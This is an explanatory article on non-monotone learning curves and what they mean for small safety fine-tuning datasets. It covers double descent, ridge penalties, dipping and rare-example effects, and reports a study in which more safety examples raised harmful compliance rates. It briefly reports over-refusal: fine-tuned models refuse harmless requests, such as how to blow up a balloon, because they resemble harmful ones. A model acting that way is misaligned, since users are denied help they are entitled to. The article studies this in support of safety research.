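# Non-monotone learning curves and the design of small safety fine-tuning datasets

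## What is a learning curve, and what would it mean for more safety data to make a model worse?

A learning curve plots a model's performance on new data against the number of training examples. Performance can get worse as the training set grows, although most people expect it to improve or at least hold steady. Learning theorists have known about such declines for decades and have proved that they occur in some simple models. This matters to developers of language models because they often correct a model's behaviour by training it further on a small set of safety examples, which show the wanted response to a risky request. These sets range from a few dozen examples to a few thousand, so one more round of data collection can easily double them.

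Suppose a team trains a chat model on a mixture that includes 100 safety examples, then tests it with harmful requests. The team writes 100 more examples, adds them to the mixture, retrains from the same starting point and repeats the test. The model now answers a larger share of the requests harmfully.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports something close to this. The study trained four open models of seven to nine billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of safety examples. Mistral-7B complied with 6% of the harmful requests in the MaliciousInstruct benchmark after training with 256 safety examples, 12% with 512, 8% with 1,024, and 4% with 2,048. Gemma-2-9B went from 3% to 11%, then to 7% and 4%. Qwen2.5-7B had a smaller, temporary rise at 512 examples, while Llama-3.1-8B improved at every step. On a second benchmark, AdvBench, all four models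 stayed at or below 4% throughout. In these runs, the safety responses explained the harm but left out the stock phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't". When the responses included it, compliance rose by at most three percentage points between 256 and 512 examples.

Whether the extra examples made those models worse depends on what one averages over, what one measures, and what else changed when the examples were added.

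### The expected curve and the single dataset

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the standard definition. Let P be the distribution that examples come from, Sₙ a training set of n independent draws from P, and A the procedure that turns a training set into a model. The risk R of a model is its average loss on new examples from P. The learning curve is then the expected risk

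R̄(n) = E[ R(A(Sₙ)) ],

where the average runs over all the training sets of size n that one might have drawn. The curve is monotone if R̄(n+1) ≤ R̄(n) for every n, so that one more example never hurts on average.

Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, define degrees of monotonicity. A learner is locally monotone at size n, for one distribution, if adding a single example to a training set of that size does not increase the expected loss. It is weakly monotone if this holds for every distribution on the domain once n passes some threshold N, and globally monotone if it holds for every distribution from the first example on. These definitions depend on the chosen loss, so a learner can be monotone in the loss it minimises and still get worse on another measure. This matters for safety data because nobody trains a model directly on its rate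 of harmful answers.

The team with its 100 new examples can't observe R̄(n). It has one dataset that grew, so it sees two points on what Viering and Loog call an individual learning curve. Imagine twenty teams that each draw 100 safety examples from the same source, train, and then draw 100 more and retrain. If harmful answers fall for seventeen teams and rise for three, by similar amounts, the learning curve falls, even though three teams have worse models than before. Loog and Viering (2022) point out in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* that any single draw can be arbitrarily bad by chance, so a rise is surprising only when it occurs in the expectation.

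Training a language model adds another source of randomness. A random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs on identical data can differ. An estimate of the expected curve should therefore average over seeds as well as datasets. Kim and Kim report one figure for each model and dataset size, so their results are individual curves.

The relevant curve depends on the decision. A team about to release a particular model should look at how that model performs, however unlucky its training set was, while a team deciding whether to pay for another 500 examples should look at expected performance across possible training sets.

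### How widely people assume monotone curves

The belief that more training data makes a model better is very widespread. In a standard textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state that the learning curve must start to fall once the training set is larger than the VC-dimension, a measure of how rich a class of models is. Loog and Viering collect this and several similar statements, including the claim in Duda, Hart and Stork's *Pattern Classification* that the decay is monotone for many real-world problems. They also report that the meta-review of their own 2019 paper described monotone behaviour as "folk wisdom". In their experience, practitioners who hear of counterexamples tend to reply that these occur only in artificial settings.

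That reply is now hard to defend for classical methods. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) computed learning curves for about two dozen standard learners on 72 curated tabular datasets, with 25 repeats per curve. It found that 11.1% of the curves were significantly non-monotone, where chance alone should produce at most 5%. A few learners produced most of these curves, and ensembles of decision trees produced very few. So the folk wisdom that more data helps is usually right, but how often it fails depends heavily on the method. None of these learners was a language model, so the percentages do not carry over to language models.

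Language model researchers usually don't state the assumption that more data helps, but Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) do in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They write that each independent example adds new information about the distribution and that theoretical error bounds typically improve with dataset size, so developers use millions of examples when they can get them.

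### Fine-tuning and the safety measures

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on pairs of a prompt x and a target response y. The loss for a pair is −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), which is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on a small batch of pairs. One pass through the dataset is an epoch. Safety fine-tuning is the same procedure with safety examples in the dataset, either alone or mixed with ordinary ones.

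Many teams do not adjust all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices, which it trains. The rank r is the inner dimension of that product. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, a rank of 64 means training 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four commercial tasks. They found that LoRA recovered a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss while training between 3.1% and 12.6% of the parameters. Kim and Kim used a version of LoRA at rank 64.

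Developers also train on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. In a safety pair, the preferred response is typically a refusal and the other is a harmful answer.

Tests of the fine-tuned model often use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, usually because they resemble harmful ones. For example, one of Kim and Kim's fine-tuned models correctly refused to explain how to blow up a house but also refused to explain how to blow up a balloon.

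Both measures need a judge, a model or classifier that labels each response, and the results depend heavily on the labelling rules. Kim and Kim used one language model as judge but gave it different instructions for the two tests. On harmful requests, the judge counted any attempt to supply the information as compliance, even after a disclaimer. On harmless requests, it counted any disclaimer or ethical caution as refusal, even if the answer followed. A model that warns and then answers therefore scores worse on both tests. If additional safety examples made warnings more common and changed nothing else, measured over-refusal would rise even though users still got their answers.

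### What counts as worse

When error rises with more training data, the rise may be temporary or permanent. In sample-wise double descent, error climbs to a peak and then falls again as data is added. In dipping, the best expected performance occurs at a finite training size, and no amount of further data restores it. A team with a small safety dataset can get past a temporary rise by collecting more data, but if the rise is permanent, it should stop adding data or change its method. Testing only two or three dataset sizes will rarely show which kind of rise it is. If Kim and Kim had stopped at 512 examples, their Mistral results would have looked like a simple case of safety data making the model worse.

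More safety data may also worsen a behaviour that the new examples were not meant to change. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training mixture, made models substantially safer, but that too much safety training led them to refuse safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones. In that case the curve for harmful answers falls while the curve for over-refusal rises, and both can be smooth. Fine-tuning commonly affects behaviours other than the one being trained. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models on one commercial task and scored them on the other three, every average score fell below that of the untrained model, by 0.05 to 0.44. It takes no special theory of learning curves to explain why a model trained to refuse will refuse more, but an increase in harmful answers after more training on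 refusals is more surprising.

Whether fine-tuning made a model less safe depends on which model it is compared with. *DataRx* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning for particular tasks erodes safety, subtracts the attack success rate of the original model from that of the fine-tuned one. A positive difference means that fine-tuning as a whole left the model less safe. A learning curve instead compares models fine-tuned on n examples with models fine-tuned on more than n. Fine-tuned models can be much safer than the original at every dataset size, even if adding examples makes them less safe over part of the range. Kim and Kim also tested the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B that its developer released, and it complied with 78% of the MaliciousInstruct requests, so 12% is a good result by comparison, even though it is twice 6%.

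### Three ways to add 100 examples

Adding 100 safety examples to a training mixture necessarily changes something else too, so a full description of the experiment must include that other change. Suppose the original mixture has 900 ordinary examples and 100 safety examples, and the team trains for three epochs in batches of ten, which takes 300 steps. When the team adds 100 more safety examples, it can keep the number of epochs, the number of steps or the total number of examples the same.

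| | Ordinary examples | Safety examples | Steps | Passes over the data | Ordinary items shown | Safety items shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 900 | 100 | 300 | 3 | 2,700 | 300 |
| Epochs fixed | 900 | 200 | 330 | 3 | 2,700 | 600 |
| Steps fixed | 900 | 200 | 300 | 2.73 | 2,455 | 545 |
| Total fixed | 800 | 200 | 300 | 3 | 2,400 | 600 |

If harmful answers rise when the number of epochs is fixed, the 30 extra steps may be the cause, since longer training can do damage by itself. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples and saw the loss on held-out data reach its minimum by about two epochs and then climb. Fixing the number of steps rules out that cause, but the model then sees each of the original 100 safety examples 2.73 times on average instead of three. Fixing the total number of examples means removing 100 ordinary ones, and their absence may explain the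 rise. Mixtures of a set size are common. *Think Before Refusal* (2025), for instance, uses 2,000 pairs, of which 1,800 are ordinary and 200 concern safety. Increasing the safety examples to 300 within that total would mean removing 100 ordinary ones.

Results from ordinary fine-tuning show that the way data and training steps are counted can reverse a conclusion. O'Neill and colleagues kept the number of items shown constant and replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fewer passes over 10,000. Held-out loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Kopiczko and colleagues also kept the number of steps constant, but trained on long worked solutions and got the opposite result. Their Olmo3-7B model averaged 17% on three reasoning benchmarks after one pass over 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes over only 1,600. Much of the gap seems to come from unfinished answers, since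 the single-pass models finished only 24% of their responses, compared with about 89% for the models trained for 32 passes.

The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because O'Neill and colleagues measured loss and Kopiczko and colleagues measured correct answers. Kopiczko and colleagues saw accuracy improve while held-out loss got worse, and O'Neill and colleagues saw task scores hold or rise through eight epochs while loss climbed. Neither group trained on safety examples, but two safety teams could well reach opposite conclusions about the same extra data if one tracked loss and the other tracked harmful answers.

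Training settings alone can create a peak in a learning curve. Yan and colleagues traced several peaks in their neural-network curves to an interaction between batch size and training set size. Viering and Loog recommend retuning such settings at every dataset size, because the best values can depend strongly on that size. Retuning shows more fairly what each amount of data can achieve, but it means that the settings change along the curve as well as the amount of data.

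Kim and Kim fixed training at ten epochs with a batch size of 64, so going from 256 to 512 safety examples increased training from 200 steps to 240. It also raised the safety share of the mixture from a fifth to a third. Either change, or chance, might explain the rise in harmful answers. Training on the smaller mixture for twelve epochs would also take 240 steps, so doing this with a few seeds would show whether longer training is enough to produce the rise.

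## Why can test error rise as training examples are added?

Extra examples can raise test error even when chance, training length and the data mixture are ruled out as causes. The clearest case is linear regression, where sample-wise double descent follows from an exact formula for the expected error. The proof covers only linear models, and applying it to language models requires assumptions that may well be false.

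### The formula for linear regression

Suppose each example has d features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. These features are isotropic, meaning that no direction is special. The label is y = β·x + ε, where x is the vector of features, β is the vector of true weights, and ε is random noise with variance v. Let S be the squared length of β, which measures the strength of the signal. A learner uses n examples to produce an estimate w of β. Its excess risk is its expected squared error on a new example, minus the unavoidable error v. With isotropic features, this is the expected squared distance between w and β.

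If n is larger than d, least squares picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the training set. If n is smaller than d, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training set exactly, and the outcome depends on which one the learner reaches. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent from zero ends at the shortest one. Each step adds a combination of the training examples to the weights, so the weights never leave the space those examples span, and only one exact fit lies in that space.

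Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the expected risk of this method for every n and d. When the learner uses all d features, the excess risk is

S(1 − n/d) + v·n/(d − n − 1) for n < d − 1,

v·d/(n − d − 1) for n > d + 1,

and it is infinite when n is d − 1, d or d + 1.

The term S(1 − n/d) is the error from the signal that the learner has missed. With n examples, the estimate can capture only the part of β that lies in the n directions those examples span. Because the directions are random, that part accounts for n/d of β's squared length on average. This error shrinks steadily as n grows and reaches zero at n = d.

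The other term, v·n/(d − n − 1), is the error from fitting noise as if it were signal. A case with two features shows why it can become so large. Suppose the true weights are both zero, so every label would be zero without noise. The first example is (1, 0) with label 0, and the learner correctly ends up with weights (0, 0). The second example is (1, 0.1), and noise gives it a label of 0.5. The only weights that fit both examples are (0, 5), so the squared error jumps from 0 to 25. The second weight is large because the two examples point in almost the same direction, and an exact fit has to turn a difference of 0.1 in one feature into a difference of 0.5 in the label.

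The same thing happens with many features. The noise in each label adds v/r² to the error, where r is the length of the part of that example perpendicular to all the others. r² follows a chi-squared distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, so it tends to shrink as n grows toward d. The average of 1/r² is 1/(d − n − 1), and summing over the n examples gives the formula. Close to n = d, r is sometimes so small that this average is infinite.

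Beyond n = d, no weights fit every label exactly, so least squares fits them approximately and averages out their noise. S drops out of the formula because the examples now span the whole space.

### A worked example

Take d = 100, S = 1 and v = 0.25.

| Examples | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
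| 110 | 0 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The risk reaches its first minimum at 49 examples. Between 74 and 126 examples, the learner does worse than it would with all its weights at zero, and it needs 135 examples to beat its result with 49. After that, more data always helps, so the rise is temporary and does not count as dipping.

The peak in average test error also shows up in single datasets. Li, Xie and Wang (2020), in *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator*, calculated how much the risk varies between datasets and plotted 95% bands for 100 features and 1 to 200 examples. Below 100 examples, they found pairs of sizes where the band for the larger dataset lies entirely above the band for the smaller one, so an unlucky sample cannot account for the rise between those sizes.

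Less noise makes the peak narrower. In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) simulated 1,000 features with S = 1 and v = 0.01, and the averages over 50 trials closely matched the theory. At this noise level, the formula's first minimum is at about 900 examples, so the risk rises only over the last 100 or so examples before the threshold. With no noise, the risk falls smoothly to zero.

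Test error can still rise when every label is correct. Belkin and colleagues also analyze a learner that uses only some of the relevant features. The signal from the missing features adds to v in the formula, so a pattern the model cannot represent disturbs the fit just as random noise would.

### Starting from pretrained weights

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights w₀ instead of zero, so the new weights are w₀ + u, where u is the change that training makes. u has to fit the pretrained model's error, y − w₀·x, which equals (β − w₀)·x + ε. This is the original problem with β − w₀ in place of β. Gradient descent starts with u = 0 and finds the shortest u that fits, so it ends at the exact fit nearest to the pretrained weights. The formula still holds if S is the squared distance between the pretrained weights and the target.

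*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson, 2021) shows that, in the noise-free case, the fine-tuned weights match the target in every direction the new examples span and keep their pretrained values in all other directions.

Good pretraining makes S small but does not reduce the noise in the new labels. The first example changes the risk by v/(d − 2) − S/d, so it raises the risk when v is larger than about S. Suppose pretraining has reduced S to 0.1 in the worked example, with v still at 0.25. The risk starts at 0.10, rises to 0.31 after 50 examples and 2.51 after 90, then falls to 0.25 after 200 and returns to 0.10 only after 351. Hastie and colleagues prove a general version for large problems, showing that if the signal is no bigger than the noise, fitting fewer examples than there are features is always worse than not training.

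In this model, a small dataset does harm more easily when the starting point is better, because a nearly correct model has little left to gain but absorbs just as much noise. At 200 examples, the excess risk is about 0.25 whether S was 1 or 0.1, which is a large improvement if S was 1 and a serious loss if it was 0.1.

The same situation might arise in safety fine-tuning if a chat model already handles most risky requests well and the new examples contradict each other. For example, one writer may have refused to explain how to pick a lock while another answered. The linear result suggests that training the model until it reproduces every such response could make it worse. This is a conjecture, because S and v are defined for the linear model and have no agreed counterpart in a language model.

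Under this formula, the risk when n is far below d is approximately S + (v − S)·n/d, a straight line that slopes up if v is larger than S and down if it is smaller. If d were the number of trained weights, which can run to hundreds of thousands per matrix even with LoRA, a safety dataset of a few thousand examples would be far below the peak, and each example would barely change the model. In practice a few hundred examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the isotropic assumption must be badly wrong for language models, with some directions mattering much more than others.

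Shachaf and colleagues simulated a case like this with 1,000 features, where 50 directions had five times the variance of the rest. They compared two pretrained models at the same distance from the target. One differed from the target only in the 50 high-variance directions, and its loss dropped to zero well before 1,000 examples. The other already matched the target in those directions, and its loss was lower with very few examples but fell more slowly. The distance to the target therefore doesn't predict the curve on its own.

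The number of trained weights can also be a poor predictor of where the peak occurs. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) describes a physical network with 32 adjustable parameters whose loss peaked at only five training points. Experiments that vary the LoRA rank test this relationship in language models.

### When fine-tuning is approximately linear

There is a reason to take the linear model more seriously than a loose analogy. If training changes a network's weights only slightly, its output is approximately

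f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to them. The gradient plays the part of the feature vector, and the change in the weights plays the part of u. The output can still depend on the input in a complicated way, since only the dependence on the weights is linear. Hastie and colleagues caution that this holds only while the weights stay close to where they began. A network that moves further also learns new features, and then the formula no longer describes it.

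Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied when the linear approximation is good. They added a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights, and proved a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linear version. The bound grows with training time. The proof also assumes squared loss, whereas developers normally train language models on the log-probability of tokens. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning without such a penalty did not always behave linearly.

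The linear theory of the peak is best justified where the peak is least likely to appear. The penalty that keeps a network close to linear is ridge regularization around the pretrained weights, which is also the standard way to remove the peak.

### Removing the peak with a penalty

Ridge regression minimises the squared error on the training set plus λ times the squared length of the weights. For fine-tuning, the natural version penalises the squared length of the change in the weights, u. A large λ prevents the learner from fitting noise with very large weights, but it also makes the learner pick up the signal more slowly.

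In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that the right λ removes the peak in the isotropic model. With the best λ for each n, adding an example never increases the expected risk, whatever the true weights, the noise level or the number of features. The best λ is d·v/S for every n. A larger λ also gives a monotone curve, though with higher risk at each n, so expected risk can rise with n only when λ is too small.

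In the worked example the best λ is 25, and a standard large-d approximation gives a risk of about 0.64 after 50 examples, 0.43 after 90, 0.35 after 110 and 0.18 after 200. With S = 0.1 the best λ is 250, and the risk falls from 0.10 with no examples to about 0.09 after 50 and 0.06 after 200. The same noisy examples that made the unpenalised model much worse now help a little. Because the formula for the best λ contains the ratio v/S, a better pretrained model, which has a smaller S, needs a larger penalty for moving away from its original weights.

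The theorem requires normally distributed isotropic features, a truly linear relationship, and noise of the same size everywhere. The same paper gives a counterexample for data that don't meet these conditions. One feature always comes with a label of 1, and a second feature, present in 2% of examples, comes with a label of +20 or −20 at random. Going from one training example to two raises the best achievable ridge risk slightly, from below 8.157 to above 8.179. The risk rises because a single λ has to serve both features, and the noisy one needs a much stronger penalty than the clean one. A safety dataset that mixes many clear-cut requests with a few strongly disputed ones might have a similar problem.

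For normally distributed features with unequal variances, Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that tuned ridge regression is still monotone, and checked this numerically but did not prove it. In one simulation, 15 directions had ten times the variance of 15 others. The test error of unpenalised regression peaked near 15 examples and again at 30, and tuning λ for each dataset size removed both peaks. Tuning had the same benefit beyond linear data, in a classifier of clothing images built on 500 random features. They also trained convolutional networks with varying amounts of weight decay, the neural-network form of the ridge penalty. With the best amount, test error was largely monotone in the size of the network, but they did not vary the number of examples in that test.

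Developers do not know S or v, so they must choose λ by testing several values on held-out data. Hastie and colleagues prove that cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the dataset, finds the best ridge penalty in the limit of large problems. They note that stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. A team with 100 safety examples can hold out only a few to tune the penalty or the stopping time.

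### Double descent in neural networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported the best-known experiments outside linear models in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). They trained image classifiers and translation models from scratch, varying model size, training length and the number of training examples.

"Deep Double Descent" predicts where the peak should fall by defining the effective model complexity of a training procedure, which is the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. This is the interpolation threshold, measured in examples. It depends on the data and the training schedule as well as the network, so training for longer raises it. The paper hypothesises that test error behaves oddly when the size of the training set is close to this number. It gives no principled rule for what counts as "close to zero" or for how wide the range of affected training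 set sizes is.

Adding examples has two effects on the graph of test error against model size. It lowers the curve overall, and it shifts the peak to the right, because a larger dataset takes a larger model to fit. For a model on the rising side of the shifted peak, the shift can raise test error by more than the overall improvement lowers it.

For some model sizes, six-layer transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, were worse at translating German into English when trained on 18,000 samples than on 4,000. They had higher perplexity on new text, which means they gave lower probability to the correct next token. The data had no added noise. Convolutional networks trained on small photographs mostly showed a plateau instead. For a range of network sizes, four times as many images brought no improvement, and outside that range more images helped.

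Label noise, which in these experiments meant replacing a set share of the training labels with random ones, makes the peak much more prominent. On one photograph dataset, test error was flat around the threshold when the labels were clean, and it developed a peak once the researchers randomised some of them. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work, adds that the peak is smaller and easy to miss without this noise. The researchers doubted that randomness itself is the cause. If one replaced the random labels with the output of a scrambling rule too complicated for the network to learn, the labels would be perfectly predictable in principle, but the peak would look the same. They thought the real cause was a mismatch between the data and what the model can represent, which agrees with the role of missing features in the linear formula.

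Later work also finds that the peak depends on conditions such as label noise. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that label noise strengthens the peak and shifts it to larger models, but that a peak at the interpolation threshold is not universal in deep learning. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which label noise and the network's nonlinearity each produced a separate peak as the training set grew.

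Early stopping strongly affects whether more data raises test error. The *Deep Double Descent* experiments trained some image models for up to 4,000 epochs. The researchers reported no case where more data hurt when they stopped training at the best moment, although they knew of no reason to rule one out. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that practices like early stopping may explain why double descent generally does not appear when researchers plot language models' performance against their size. Those plots concern training from scratch on huge datasets, so they provide little evidence about fine-tuning on a few hundred safety examples shown ten times each.

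The choice of measure also affects whether a peak is visible. In the physical network with 32 parameters, the loss had a clear peak but the share of wrong classifications did not. Very wrong answers add heavily to the loss, while the share of wrong classifications counts every wrong answer equally. The attack success rate is closer to this second measure, so a peak in a safety model's loss need not produce a peak in harmful answers.

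### An explanation from data compression

A 2026 account by Cheng and Spiegel attributes the peak to the decision to rely on one fitted model. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) start from the fact that a model's log loss on a piece of data equals the length of the code needed to store that data using the model's probabilities. A high test loss therefore means a wasteful code. They prove that the excess loss of the best-fitting model is at most the sum of four costs:

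- the effect of the true distribution lying outside what the model class can represent;
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing the right parameters in advance;
- the cost of starting from an imperfect prior, meaning an initial weighting of the possible parameters;
- the cost of using the single best-fitting model instead of a Bayes predictor, which averages the predictions of all models in proportion to how plausible the data make them.

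The unavoidable cost can only grow or stay level as the model class gets larger, so it cannot produce a peak followed by a descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspected that the last cost causes the peak. To test this, they trained convolutional networks of different widths on 50,000 photographs with 20% of the labels randomised. They approximated the Bayes predictor by adding noise to the training steps, so that the weights moved among plausible models, and averaging the predictions along the way. Test error for individual networks had the usual peak near the interpolation threshold, but the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

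They then randomised every label. The best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, which has a loss of 2.303. The networks can represent that prediction exactly, so the first source of error disappears. Near the threshold, the averaged predictor had a loss of 2.303, but the ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they had memorised random labels and were making confident predictions from them.

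The same is true of the linear model. Suppose the prior for β is a normal distribution centred on zero, with an expected squared length of S. The Bayes predictor is then ridge regression with λ = d·v/S, the penalty that removes the peak. In the worked example with 90 training examples, the exact fit has a risk of 2.60 and the Bayes predictor has a risk of about 0.43. For fine-tuning, the prior is centred on the pretrained weights instead of zero.

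The evidence for this account is incomplete because the theorem gives only an upper bound, not an exact breakdown, and Cheng and Spiegel did not measure all four costs in their networks. They also varied network width while keeping the dataset fixed, so their experiments do not directly show what happens as examples are added.

They also averaged ordinary networks that differed only in their seeds, which is easier in practice. With 20% label noise, averaging 32 networks made the error curve monotone. With fully random labels, averaging 16 shrank the peak but did not remove it. In linear fine-tuning, averaging over seeds changes nothing, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights and ends at the same nearest fit. Close agreement between seeds is therefore no evidence that the model is away from the peak. To end at different fits, the runs would have to use different samples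 of the training data.

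## What other causes make a learning curve rise?

Double descent occurs near the point where a model can only just fit its training data. Expected error can also rise far from that point, even in a model with a single weight. The error can rise because minimising the training loss selects the wrong rule, because a few rare examples distort the fit, because robust training requires too wide a margin, or because new data introduces a misleading pattern.

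### Dipping

Loog and Viering give two conditions for dipping, the permanent kind of rise. The learner must minimise something other than the measure plotted on the curve, and the model must be unable to represent the true pattern. Classifiers usually meet the first condition because the error rate is hard to minimise directly, so training uses a smoother substitute such as squared error.

Loog and Viering point to an extreme example from *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012). A learner predicts a label of +1 or −1 from one number, x. Suppose nine in ten examples lie close to zero and have labels that match the sign of x, so the label is +1 at x = 0.01 and −1 at x = −0.01. The other tenth lie far from zero and have the opposite labels, −1 at x = 1 and +1 at x = −1. The learner predicts the sign of w·x and chooses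 w to minimise the squared error (w·x − y)², where y is the label. Any positive w is wrong on 10% of examples, and any negative w is wrong on 90%.

With one training example, the learner usually gets a point near zero and ends up with w = 100, which has the right sign. If it gets a far point, w is −1. Its expected error is therefore 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. Larger training sets are more likely to include a far point, and a single far point makes w negative in any set of up to 100 examples.

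| Training examples | Chance that w is positive | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18% |
| 5 | 59% | 43% |
| 10 | 35% | 62% |
| 20 | 12% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 90% |

The far points outweigh the near ones because a change in w alters the prediction at x = 1 a hundred times as much as at x = 0.01. With unlimited data, the learner settles on w = −0.91, which minimizes the expected squared error. That error falls from 918 after one example to 0.92 in the limit, while the error rate climbs to 90%. Ben-David and colleagues prove that examples like this exist for every convex training loss, a class that includes the usual losses for linear classifiers. In such examples, the best rule can have an error rate arbitrarily close to zero while the learner's error rate is close to 100%.

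A more flexible model can fix this, but more data can't. A cubic curve passes through all four points, so a learner that fits cubics would get every case right. Viering and Loog note that a learner cannot dip if it always reaches the best possible error with unlimited data.

Safety fine-tuning meets the first condition, since training minimises the log loss on tokens while developers care about harmful answers. One hypothesis is that a few long, unusual responses could dominate the loss, as the far points do here. If those responses were partial answers to borderline requests, the model might become more willing to answer plainly harmful ones. This would happen only if the model were also unable to treat the two kinds of request differently. That seems unlikely for a large language model, although a very low LoRA rank or a strong penalty on changing the weights would make it more plausible.

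### Rare examples that distort the fit

A learning curve can rise even when it plots the same loss that training minimises. Loog and colleagues proved this for linear models trained with squared error, absolute error or hinge loss (the standard loss for support vector machines). For every training set size, they construct a distribution on which adding one more example raises the expected loss. The effect can therefore occur in large datasets as well as small ones, and it does not depend on the number of weights.

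In one simple problem, a learner fits a straight line through the origin to data with only two possible points, (0.1, 1) and (1, 1). No such line fits both, because the first point needs a slope of 10 and the second a slope of 1. *Explaining Two Strange Learning Curves* (Chen, Loog and Krijthe, 2023) analyses a version in which (1, 1) turns up once in 1,000 examples. A small training set probably contains only the common point, which gives a slope of 10 and an expected squared error of 0.081. If one of ten examples is the rare point, the slope drops to 1.74 and the expected error rises to 0.68.

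A larger training set is more likely to contain the rare point, so the expected error rises from 0.082 with one example to 0.087 with ten, and peaks at about 0.096 near 70 examples. After that, the common examples increasingly outweigh the rare ones, and the expected error falls to 0.079 at 1,000 examples and tends to 0.074.

Chen and colleagues traced the rise to variance, meaning how much the fitted slope differs from one training set to another. A strong enough ridge penalty removed the rise over the range they tested, from 1 to 40 examples. But a weak penalty can also cause a rise, as Loog and colleagues found in a case where the unpenalised curve fell steadily.

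With absolute error, the rises never stop. Suppose the rare point now makes up a tenth of the data. The learner always picks a slope of 1 or 10, and it picks 10, the worse choice, when fewer than one in 11 of its examples are the rare point. With 11 examples, it picks 10 only if none of them is the rare point, but with 12 it also picks 10 if one of them is. The expected error therefore rises from 0.838 to 0.869 when the twelfth example is added. Chen and colleagues prove that such a jump recurs every 11 examples for ever, although the jumps shrink and the overall trend is downward.

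Both curves depend on a model that cannot fit the data. Loog and colleagues also showed that estimates of a normal distribution's variance can get worse with more data, but their proof used data that were not normal. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that this cannot happen when the data are normal. Once there are enough examples for the expected loss to be finite, each new one lowers it by less than the one before. GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, derived the proofs.

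A learning curve can rise even when the model is correct, if the learner starts out with exactly the right answer. Loog and Viering describe a learner that estimates how often a coin lands heads. It starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, so it predicts heads with probability 1/2, which is exactly right if the coin is fair. After one flip it gives probability 2/3 to whichever side came up, and its expected log loss rises from 0.693 to 0.752. The loss reaches 0.765 after two flips and then gradually returns to 0.693.

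In safety fine-tuning, a kind of request that makes up one in 1,000 risky prompts has about a 10% chance of appearing in a set of 100 examples, and a 63% chance of appearing in a set of 1,000. If the model can't yet distinguish it from more common requests, training on the first such example might worsen its responses to the common ones. This too is a hypothesis. If it is right, collecting more examples from the same source should eventually correct those responses.

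### Robust training

Adversarial training prepares a model for attackers who alter its inputs. For each training example, it finds the change within some distance ε that increases the model's loss the most, and trains the model to get the altered example right. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) found in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that the effect of adding training data on such a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on ε.

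Their clearest example is deliberately artificial. It has 100 columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier sets a boundary in each column and calls everything above it positive. Before training, every boundary is at zero, so every point is on the correct side. If a positive point then appears in the training set, the boundary in its column has to drop to μ − ε so that the point stays above it even after an attack lowers the point by ε. When ε is larger than 2μ, the boundary falls below −μ, and the classifier wrongly calls the negative point in that column positive.

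Every column that contains a training example therefore has one of its two points wrong. The expected error is 5% after 10 examples and 32% after 100, and it approaches 50% as the training set grows. It never falls, because more examples in a column can only change which of its two points is wrong. If ε is smaller than 2μ, the error stays at zero for every training set size.
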